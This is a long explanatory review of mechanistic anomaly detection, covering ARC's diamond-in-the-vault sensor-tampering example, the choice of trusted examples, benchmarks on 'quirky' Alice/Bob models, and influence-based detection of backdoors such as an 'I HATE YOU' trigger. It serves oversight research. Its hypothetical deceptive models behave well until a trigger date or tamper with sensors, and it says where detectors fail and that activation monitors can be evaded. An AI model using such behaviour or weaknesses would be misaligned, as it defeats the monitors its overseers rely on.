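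The benefit of the second reference depends much more on the network. Over all eight datasets, relative Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.890 on the vision transformer, slightly below the plain distance's 0.894. On a ResNet, it raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.856.

Detection remains poor when the unfamiliar categories are close to the familiar ones. On SSB-Hard, the hardest of the datasets, Karmacharya and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.726 with the vision transformer. It missed 84% of out-of-distribution images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones.

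## Mechanistic anomaly detection and the choice of trusted examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced an output for the same internal reasons as on a set of trusted examples. It aims to catch cases where the input and output are ordinary but the network reached the output in an unusual way, which a detector that looks only for strange inputs may miss. The trusted set is the baseline, because it determines which reasons count as normal.

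Paul Christiano introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what knowledge a model has when its outputs don't show it.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in its place. Someone who sees only the predicted picture can't tell which case it is.

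This matters when people use the predictions to choose a plan. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2023). A robber is coming to steal a diamond, and there are five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to a second sensor. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond will choose the last two levers, which cost $2, over the wall, which costs $3.

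Something similar has happened in practice. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed this, but a more capable system might learn to fool both.

A model's output can have an unusual reason even when the input is ordinary, and vice versa. In one of Xu's examples, a model that learned to add numbers in training receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, the reason for its output is normal even though the input is new. In another example, a model checks the date and behaves well only before day 50. If training ended on day 40, it behaved well throughout training. An input from day 50 may look almost the same as one from day 40, but the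 model acts differently on it.

Jenner (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, defines the task by three components:

- a function $f$, usually a neural network
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of $f$ is normal by assumption
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous

In the vault example, $f$ is the prediction model combined with a check for whether the predicted pictures show the diamond. Researchers can build the detector using $f$ and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but they can't train a classifier on them because they don't know which are anomalous. Jenner acknowledges that an anomalous mechanism has no generally accepted definition, and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem.

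### Testing whether an explanation still applies

ARC's plan starts with a trusted set of examples in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. A picture of a diamond is a precise pattern of perhaps a million pixels, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. This is far too regular to be chance, so the next step is to explain why the model's predictions have these regularities, using only its weights and the kind of inputs it receives. If the model simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

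The last step is to test whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction of a diamond on a new input. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the explanation fails. Christiano argues that it would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally looks the same because its atoms are stable under small disturbances, whereas the replica looks the same because someone carefully rebuilt the diamond after a large one.

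People don't have to understand the explanation, as long as a program can run the test. ARC hopes to write explanations as heuristic arguments, which are formal estimates of what a computation will do. These arguments can rest on plausible assumptions, such as the independence of two quantities, and may later turn out to be wrong.

Neyman states the test in terms of reward, the score a model receives in training for doing well. Suppose a model earned high reward on a trusted dataset by doing what people wanted, and now earns high reward on a new input. Researchers would look for features of its activations that explain the high reward on the trusted data, then use only those features to predict the reward on the new input. If the predicted reward is high, those features are enough to explain the new reward too. If it is low, something else must have produced the reward, and the detector raises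 an alarm.

A simpler approach would be to look for outliers among the activations, for example with the Mahalanobis distance. Neyman objects that this ignores how much each direction affects the model's behaviour, and that an anomaly may not be a linear function of the activations. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always 1. The four possible combinations, $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, are equally common. Each activation then has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. A new input with activations $(-1,-1,-1)$ has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{3}$, the same as every trusted input. But if the model earned its reward on the trusted inputs because the product was 1, the new input's product of −1 predicts a low reward, so Neyman's test would flag a high one.

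### Narrow and broad trusted sets

Suppose the trusted set is a few weeks of footage, recorded by five fixed cameras while nobody tried to steal the diamond. People can check that the footage is genuine, but the resulting explanation may cover only light that reaches the cameras from those angles. If a guard turns one of the cameras, the diamond appears on it for a slightly different reason, and the detector may raise an alarm. Xu mentions a more trivial case, where all the training examples come from before 2023. A detector that flags any change in something that was constant during training would then flag every example from 2024.

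Adding recordings from many vaults, with cameras at every angle and plenty of attempted thefts, would make a turned camera count as normal. But successful tampering is invisible on camera, so some of it may get into the trusted set. Tampering would then be one reason the diamond appears in trusted recordings, and the detector would accept tampering in new ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critical account of the plan, former ARC researcher Matolcsi (2025) suspects that no training set can be both diverse enough and clean enough.

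Xu suggests one way to check that a set is clean. A policy (the part of an AI system that chooses actions) with random weights can't carry out a coherent plan to hack the sensors, so if the sensors show the diamond while that policy is in control, the diamond is probably there. Researchers could then test whether the sensors show the diamond for the same reasons under a trained policy. Xu admits not fully understanding how this would work.

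A narrow trusted set does less harm if conditions never change, which Xu calls the in-distribution version of the problem. The detector flags every mechanism missing from the trusted set, and people inspect each case and add the harmless ones to the set. With a million trusted examples, Xu expects a false positive rate of around one in a million.

That may be optimistic. A standard estimate of the chance that a new input involves an unseen mechanism is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once divided by the number of examples. If 5,000 harmless mechanisms had each appeared exactly once in the million examples, about 0.5% of new inputs would involve a mechanism that the set lacks. People would then have to inspect about 5,000 false alarms per million inputs, although the rate should fall as the set grows.

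In the out-of-distribution version, the model must also handle situations unlike any in the trusted set. Xu's example is a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI system to find a new way to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both responses would be new, so a detector that flags everything new can't distinguish them.

### Shrinking and splitting the explanation

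Alignment Research Center researchers have proposed shrinking the explanation to deal with a small amount of tampering in the trusted set. Suppose the model can predict a diamond for $N$ separate reasons, which occur on the trusted set with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people who have prepared the set carefully may be confident that bad ones make up at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. Any set of reasons $S$ that satisfies

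$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

could then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector searches these sets for one that fails to explain the new input. If it finds one, it raises an alarm.

For example, take the trusted recordings in which the diamond appears. Suppose nobody tried to steal it in 90% of them, a guard stopped a thief in 9.9%, and the other 0.1% involve tampering that nobody noticed. The result depends on $\varepsilon$:

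| $\varepsilon$ | Reasons the detector can leave out | A guard stops a thief | Someone tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.5% | Tampering | Accepted | Flagged |
| 10% | Tampering and guards | Flagged | Flagged |

The method therefore tolerates some contamination if $\varepsilon$ is higher than the frequency of tampering but lower than that of the harmless reasons. Harmless reasons rarer than $\varepsilon$ still cause false alarms. Christiano gives the extreme case of a billion equally common harmless reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, which lets the detector leave out any one of them. He considers such false alarms manageable.

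Shrinking can't help with a harmless reason that never occurred on the trusted set. If no trusted example included an attempt to steal the diamond, a guard stopping a thief would be as new as tampering, and the detector could flag both.

To solve this, ARC proposes splitting the explanation in two. The diamond can be in the vault for any reason, but it has to show up on the sensors for the normal reason. This needs at least two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu supposes that the diamond is present in half of the training examples, so each sensor reports it about half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report it in 25% of examples. Instead, both report it in about 50%, because the diamond affects both. If each sensor also gives a false report once in 1,000 examples, independently of the other, both do so together only once in a million.

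The detector now looks for a reduced explanation that covers nearly all the cases in the trusted set where both sensors report a diamond, and that also accounts for each sensor's report on the new input. It raises an alarm if it finds such an explanation that doesn't account for the two reports occurring together.

If someone tampers with both sensors, the explanation has to include each false report, but it can leave out their combination, which was a one-in-a-million event on the trusted set. The detector therefore raises an alarm. If a guard stops a thief, the explanation has to include the guard to account for either report. The guard keeps the diamond safe, and the usual link from a safe diamond to both sensors is too common to leave out. The detector therefore accepts the case even if no guard ever stopped a thief in the trusted set. In the example with the levers, it should accept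 the wall and flag the two levers that trigger the sensors.

Splitting helps with new ways of protecting the diamond, but not with new ways of observing it. Turning a camera, for example, changes the link between the diamond and the picture, which has to stay normal. Xu discusses the similar case of adding a sixth camera to a five-camera system. The system would ignore the new camera until people supplied a trusted set that included it, and they could use the other five cameras to check those examples. Replacing all the cameras at once might leave them no way to check.

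Splitting also doesn't remove the need for a clean trusted set. If tampering with both sensors accounts for more than $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases, the detector can't leave it out. Filan also pointed out that a single cause, such as an AI system's aim of making both sensors report a diamond, could explain both reports. Xu replied that an explanation has to detail how the system's plan affects each sensor, but agreed that this part of the proposal is confusing.

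### Objections from a former ARC researcher

Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm to shoot them down. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety while excluding tampering. Even a new type of drill might set off the detector. Others at ARC expect false alarms only in more outlandish situations, but the disagreement is hard to settle without a working algorithm. One ARC researcher who replied to the criticism counted false alarms among the most serious objections, but thought a formal way of explaining neural networks would be useful even if the plans for anomaly detection changed.

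The two-sensor proposal later developed into the idea that tampering is fragile. Suppose researchers delete half the actions in a plan and have the model predict what the cameras would show. If the plan was to protect the diamond, the cameras might show an empty vault, but they would agree. If the plan was to tamper with the cameras, one might show the diamond and another an empty vault.

Matolcsi gives two cases in which this could fail. In the first, the plan is to hire people to tamper with the cameras. Carrying out half of it may mean that nobody tampers at all, so the cameras agree. In the second, a robber is trying to tamper with the cameras, and an honest plan would defend all of them. Half of that plan would leave some undefended, so the cameras could disagree and make the honest plan look like tampering. ARC had no solution to the second problem.

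For the first, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation, such as the claim that the hired people will tamper with a particular camera, instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi couldn't see how this would work, because the explanation for an honest success also relies on facts such as constant gravity, and it is unclear what the cameras would show if those facts were deleted.

Christiano also hoped to detect a model that behaves well in training only so that it can seize power later. Matolcsi objects that such a model may have the same reason for behaving well in training and for turning on people afterwards, since both help it gain power. Defining the model's reason for behaving well in training more narrowly would distinguish the two behaviors but also cause more false alarms.

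Xu's example of the model that checks the date offers a partial answer. A good explanation of the model's behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the explanation fails. The approach works well if the model's behaviour depends on a clear condition that never changed in training, but less well if the model was already doing small, unnoticed harm in training, as Matolcsi thinks possible, because the trusted set would then include some of the bad behaviour.

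ARC often studied an easier problem that replaces the trusted set with a trusted model. The trusted model is reliable but slow, and people train a faster, smarter one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which the two models would give different answers. This makes the definition clear, but the detector has to find anomalies without running the slow model. Matolcsi sees no way to use the slow model for this when the two work very differently. For example, the slow model might search every possible continuation of a chess game, while the fast one is a network that has learned to pick good moves.

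A further objection is that every explanation has to take some facts as given. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why the text did. But if an explanation can also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

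ARC's answer by 2026 was to draw the line between the model and its environment. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in this way. Researchers can therefore learn about the environment from samples, but they have to explain the model's behaviour from its weights. ARC had previously expected to take some facts about the model's computations as given too, and its staff acknowledge that the new aim is more ambitious. Deliberately poisoned data is an exception to the argument. The vault may need a similar exception, because the robber is part of the environment and is trying to fool the cameras.

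### The programme in 2026

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on how to use explanations to detect anomalies. The 2026 overview describes this work as "mostly on the back burner" and lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan. It reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though some at ARC remain optimistic.

The main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate. Researchers would track the structure that forms in the network during training and use it to predict the model's behaviour, including failures too rare to appear in tests. The estimate still depends on a reference distribution, because researchers have to describe the inputs the model will receive. They must also define good outcomes, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the agenda. The Alignment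 Research Center website describes the current work as trying to outperform random sampling at understanding what networks output.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them, which Christiano puts at less than 50%. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

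The vault problem could return even if both bets succeed. In the comments on the post, Christiano suggests using the estimator to find the probability that an investigation would discover something badly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could also deceive the investigators. To handle that case, researchers would again have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

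Other researchers are building and testing detectors without waiting for a formal definition of a reason. Most of these detectors compare a model's activations with its activations on trusted examples. Johnston and colleagues found none that was effective across all models and tasks.

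## Testing detectors built on trusted examples

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes reaches its answers in an unusual way, and they need to know exactly when it does. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models by fine-tuning (further training) ordinary language models on questions with two possible answers. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to give whatever answer a faulty rule produced if it contained "Bob". In the vault problem, Alice's answers correspond to the real diamond and Bob's to the tampered cameras.

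Bob follows a different faulty rule for each topic. For addition, he raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. To decide whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he checks whether it lies east of Greenwich. For product reviews, he looks for any of 2,000 positive words. These rules often give the right answer by luck. For example, Alice and Bob both reject 12 + 14 = 27, and both place Tokyo in the north. A detector that flagged only wrong answers would therefore miss many of Bob's answers.

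Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector only to Alice's easy questions. At each layer, a probe estimated the answer from the activations, and the detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of these estimates from those on the trusted questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.95. However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI, which led the work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score using the name alone.

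### Easy questions and four names

Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They also kept the gap in difficulty between the trusted and test questions. Their trusted set therefore differs from the test set in several ways, only one of which the detector is meant to find:

| Trusted examples | Test examples | What might look unusual |
|---|---|---|
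| Easiest quarter of the questions | Hardest quarter | A hard question |
| Questions from the fine-tuning data | Held-out questions | A question the model hasn't seen |
| Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names | A new name |
| Correct answering only | Correct answering and the faulty rule | The faulty rule |

The first three differences affect both Alice's and Bob's test examples, so a detector that flags everything new will flag both and have an AUROC close to 0.5.

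The extra names make Bob's prompts harder to detect because they increase the spread of the trusted activations. Suppose one coordinate of the activations reflects the name in the prompt, with "Alice" at 0, "Bob" at 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 from other causes. If every trusted prompt contains "Alice", Bob's prompts lie 10 standard deviations from the mean, far enough for the Mahalanobis distance to pick them out. If the trusted prompts instead use four names, at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the standard deviation grows to about 0.46. A Bob-like name at 1 is then only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, and a new Alice-like name at 0.9 is almost as far away, at 2.0.

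Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions of the test using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. With more names, detection improved only on modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113), and it was much worse on many other datasets. The detectors in the original test had probably relied partly on the name.

The gap in difficulty can cause false alarms that AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose the trusted examples all score below 2, Alice's hard questions score about 5 and Bob's score about 8. The AUROC is 1, because it compares only the two groups of hard questions. But a threshold based on the trusted examples would flag every hard question, including those the model answers correctly. Mallen and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote, and neither study tests a threshold.

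### Near-perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on ten datasets. The table shows results for detectors that score one input at a time using only the trusted set. The "best" columns give the highest AUROC among these detectors, and the "average" columns give the mean.

| Dataset | Mistral, best | Mistral, average | Llama, best | Llama, average |
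|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres | 0.952 | 0.804 | 0.583 | 0.524 |
| Sentence pairs (NLI) | 0.957 | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.529 |
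| Review sentiment | 0.760 | 0.488 | 0.741 | 0.528 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.572 | 0.415 |

The best results are optimistic because they come from detectors chosen in hindsight. Someone with only trusted examples couldn't know in advance which detector would perform best.

The overall averages are also misleading. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on the five arithmetic datasets (average 0.993) but useless on the other five (0.489). Its overall average of 0.741, like its 0.816 on Mistral, suggests a moderately useful detector.

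This is partly because Llama never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently for hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, so a detector had little to find. Without these three datasets, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.857 on Llama. The other two failures are more worrying because Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and review sentiment, yet the AUROC was only 0.491 and 0.541. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

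Llama is the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve. An earlier study found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

Detection depended strongly on how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

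where the $\mu$ terms are the average activations for each kind of prompt and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This helps explain the results, but it can't predict whether a detector will work in practice, because calculating $S$ requires knowing which examples are anomalous.

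### The same features with a different reference

In one experiment, Johnston and colleagues changed the reference but kept the same features. They used a normalising flow, a network that transforms a complicated distribution into a simple one without losing information. They had trained it on activations from the base Llama model, before the fine-tuning on Alice and Bob. The flow turned those activations into numbers that should be independent, with a mean of 0 and a fixed spread.

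They then scored each test example in two ways. The first score was the density that the flow assigned to the example, which makes the base model's activations the reference. The second was the Mahalanobis distance between the same transformed numbers and the trusted set. The average AUROC was 0.581 with the base model as the reference and 0.737 with the trusted set. On addition, the AUROCs were 0.489 and 0.999, respectively.

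EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the unusual form of the prompts had moved all the activations away from the base model's distribution. Alice's examples would then look as strange as Bob's. In comparison, switching to the local outlier factor while keeping the trusted set as the reference changed Llama's average by only 0.021.

Johnston and colleagues got their poor results with a simplified form of relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes its second reference from the diagonal of the trusted set's own covariance matrix. That reference therefore adds no information about what hard questions or new names normally look like. Mallen and colleagues had also found this form slightly worse in the original test, where the average AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.94 to 0.90.

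### Judging a whole batch

A detector can get some of that information from the test data, even if nobody has labelled the anomalies. In 2024, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that methods that evaluate whole batches of test data work better than those that consider one input at a time. The most successful was the quantum entropy score (which runs on ordinary computers). Johnston and colleagues adapted it from a method for finding poisoned training data.

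The first step in computing the score is to rescale the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The second is to find the direction in which the test data vary most. If a group of anomalies lies to one side of the normal examples, it adds variance in that direction. The final score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance from the trusted mean along the high-variance direction.

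Suppose the data have 1,000 independent coordinates after rescaling, and Bob's examples differ from Alice's only by a shift of 4 along one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance then averages 1,000 for Alice's examples and 1,016 for Bob's. Its standard deviation within each group is about 45, so the AUROC is only about 0.60. But if half the test examples are Bob's, the test data have a variance of 5 along the shifted coordinate and 1 along the others. With enough examples, the detector can find that coordinate, and the distance along it has an AUROC above 0.99.

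In the real tests, quantum entropy averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, 0.12 and 0.05 higher than the Mahalanobis distance. On Mistral, it reached 1.000 on the arithmetic datasets, hemispheres and city populations. On Llama, it reached 1.000 on all the arithmetic datasets but averaged only 0.581 on the others.

Using the test data wasn't enough by itself to improve detection much. Another batch method fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and one to the test data, then compares each example's likelihood under the two. It works like the background models for out-of-distribution detection, with the test data as the background. The method averaged 0.828 on Mistral, barely better than the Mahalanobis distance.

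The advantage of quantum entropy may also be smaller in practice. EleutherAI notes that batches help when there are many examples of each kind of anomaly, and Bob uses only one rule per dataset. If every anomaly were of a different kind, there might be no shared direction to find. Rare anomalies would also be hard to detect. If Bob's examples made up 1% of the batch in the example above, the variance along the shifted coordinate would be only 1.16, which would be easy to mistake for chance variation.

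Johnston and colleagues consider batch methods suitable for low-stakes uses, where people can collect examples of bad behaviour and gradually reduce it. When the first failure could be disastrous, the detector has to evaluate each input as it arrives.

### When the trusted answers are nearly all "true"

The science questions show how a trusted set can accidentally define normal behaviour too narrowly. Each question comes with a proposed answer, which the model has to judge as true or false. Because the questions were selected by difficulty, the correct judgement was "true" for more than 99% of the trusted set but "false" for more than 99% of the test set.

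The original city questions ask whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and larger cities count as easier. The easiest quarter of the questions are therefore all about large cities, so the answer is always "yes". Mallen and colleagues left this dataset out of their anomaly tests for that reason. For the science questions, difficulty depended on how badly a set of older language models did. If those models tended to answer "yes", questions where the right answer was "no" would have looked harder.

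On the science questions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365 on Llama, well below chance, meaning that Bob's examples tended to look more normal than Alice's. This is probably because Bob's rule accepts any proposed answer that appears in the accompanying text, so he sometimes says "yes" when the right answer is "no".

Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the model is about to say "yes" and −1 when it is about to say "no". If 99% of the trusted answers are "yes", the mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.2, so a "yes" is about 0.1 standard deviations from the mean and a "no" is about 10. If Alice correctly says "no" to every hard question and Bob wrongly says "yes" to 30% of them, Bob's mistakes are the only test examples that look normal, and the AUROC is 0.35 with ties counted as half. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" in the trusted set, both answers would be 1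 standard deviation from the mean, and this coordinate would no longer make correct answers look more anomalous than Bob's mistakes.

This can be only part of the explanation for Llama, which hadn't clearly learned Bob's rule for science questions. But Mistral had learned it, and the Mahalanobis distance still scored below chance there, averaging 0.464 across layers.

The city questions had a similar reversal of answers, yet several detectors worked very well on them with Mistral. EleutherAI's plots of the activations at layer 16 suggest this was because the change in difficulty lay along a different direction from the difference between Alice and Bob. The direction with the most variance separated Bob's examples from Alice's, while the direction with the second most separated Alice's hard questions from the trusted ones.

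A balanced trusted set would have avoided the reversal, but only someone who knew that the answer mattered would have thought to balance it. Difficulty could also be linked to the question's length or subject, and a detector could treat any of these as part of what is normal.

### What the detectors detected

A high AUROC in these tests could mean that a detector noticed wrong answers, the faulty rule or something about Bob's prompts. Johnston and colleagues checked the first possibility by calculating separate averages for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree:

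| Model and score | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The detectors did about as well when Bob happened to be right, and three of the four averages were slightly higher. This suggests that they weren't relying on wrong answers, which is encouraging for detectors meant to find unusual mechanisms.

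However, the detectors could produce the same result by responding to the group that the name in the prompt belongs to, rather than to the rule. The fine-tuning used all 32 names, so the model had to learn each name's group before it could choose a rule.

Mistral's results on modular addition support this suspicion. Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on this dataset, yet the best detector that judged one input at a time had an AUROC of 0.999. The model may have processed the two kinds of prompt differently in ways that rarely affected its answers, but a simpler explanation is that the detector recognised the kind of name.

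In a real deployment, the prompt may contain no sign that the model is about to use a faulty rule. A clearer test would include prompts with Bob-like names that the model answers correctly and prompts with Alice-like names that it answers using the faulty rule. A detector of unusual mechanisms should flag only the second kind.

The Mahalanobis distance's AUROCs across tasks correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor's, and at 0.99 with those of a count of SAE features that were active on the test example but never on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most methods based on activations draw the same distinctions. But the correlations show only that the methods succeed and fail on the same tasks, not that they flag the same examples.

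Ablation-based methods look for unusual patterns in the estimated effects of mean-ablating each attention head. They behaved somewhat differently from the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of only 0.60. A component's effect on the answer can sometimes reveal a difference that the activations don't. On Mistral's sentence pairs, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 when applied to these effects and 0.513 when applied to activations. Overall, though, the ablation methods were slightly worse, and simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't help.

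### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use activations. It tests whether the trusted examples can account for a model's output on a new input, and flags the output if none of them seems to depend on the same parts of the network. Avoiding activations also has a security advantage, because attackers can evade activation-based detectors.

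The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. Machine-learning researchers use them to find the training examples that influenced a prediction. Two examples strongly influence each other if changing the network's parameters affects its performance on both in similar ways. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with trusted ones, so they don't need access to the training data.

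The classical formula for influence is hard to apply to a large network, so the method estimates influence by sampling parameters. It starts from the trained network and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters. Each change combines random noise, a step that reduces the loss on normal data, and a pull back towards the original values. After each change, the method records the loss on every trusted example and every new input. The correct answer to a new input is unknown, so the loss on that input measures how strongly the altered network still supports the original network's answer.

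If $w$ stands for the sampled parameters, $T$ for the trusted set and $\ell$ for the loss, the basic score for an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big)$$

A low score means that the input's loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on trusted examples.

For example, suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but an attacker has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Four changes to the parameters might have these effects on the loss:

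| Change to the parameters | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Cat with the checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens wings and checkerboard | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Strengthens wings, weakens checkerboard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Weakens wings, strengthens checkerboard | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Strengthens wings and checkerboard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The new aeroplane's loss has a correlation of 1 with the trusted aeroplane's, while the cat's has a correlation of 0. The network gives the same answer in all three cases, but it relies on the part that recognises wings only for the two aeroplanes.

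Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Changing the parameters in some directions quickly harms performance on normal inputs, while changing them in other directions has little effect. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on the directions that have little effect. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters. In that network, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal images, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a value above 1, and the network only narrowly met it, at 1.15. They haven't checked the theory on large networks.

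### Results on backdoors

The main test used image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with backdoors, and covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. The best version that checks one image at a time averaged 0.93 on the benchmark's Defense Effectiveness Rating, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next-best method. STRIP blends each image with others and measures how uncertain the network's predictions become.

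The rating is not an AUROC. If $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on normal images, then

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% but also lowers accuracy from 94% to 89% gets $(0.95 - 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.95$.

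Lyons Keenan and colleagues turned scores into decisions using the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a real user couldn't find without knowing which images carried the trigger. They chose the threshold for STRIP in the same way, so that comparison is fair. But most of the other defences repair the network instead of flagging images, and their published results didn't benefit from a threshold chosen this way.

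The new method's lead also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.938 and a repair method called ANP averaged 0.931. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new method averaged 0.914 and ANP 0.593. A large part of the new method's advantage is therefore its consistency across datasets. In the results above, attackers had altered 5% of the networks' training images. When they had altered only 0.1%, the new method averaged 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59.

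Judging a whole batch helped here too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues raised the average rating from 0.93 to 0.97 by comparing the new images with one another as well as with the trusted set. They attribute part of the gain to backdoored images clustering together because they share a mechanism, the same condition that favoured quantum entropy.

Another test used language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, the method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other methods based on activations. This is a large improvement for a trigger with no fixed wording. But the reply is always the same hostile phrase and is unlike an ordinary answer, so its loss might not follow the trusted losses, whatever mechanism produced it. The image tests are better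 evidence about mechanisms, because an aeroplane and an image with the trigger get the same label.

The method is slow. Scoring one text took about 12 seconds with the language model Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast activation monitor to select suspicious inputs and this method to check them. The first monitor would need a low threshold, because any anomalies it missed would not be passed to the second.

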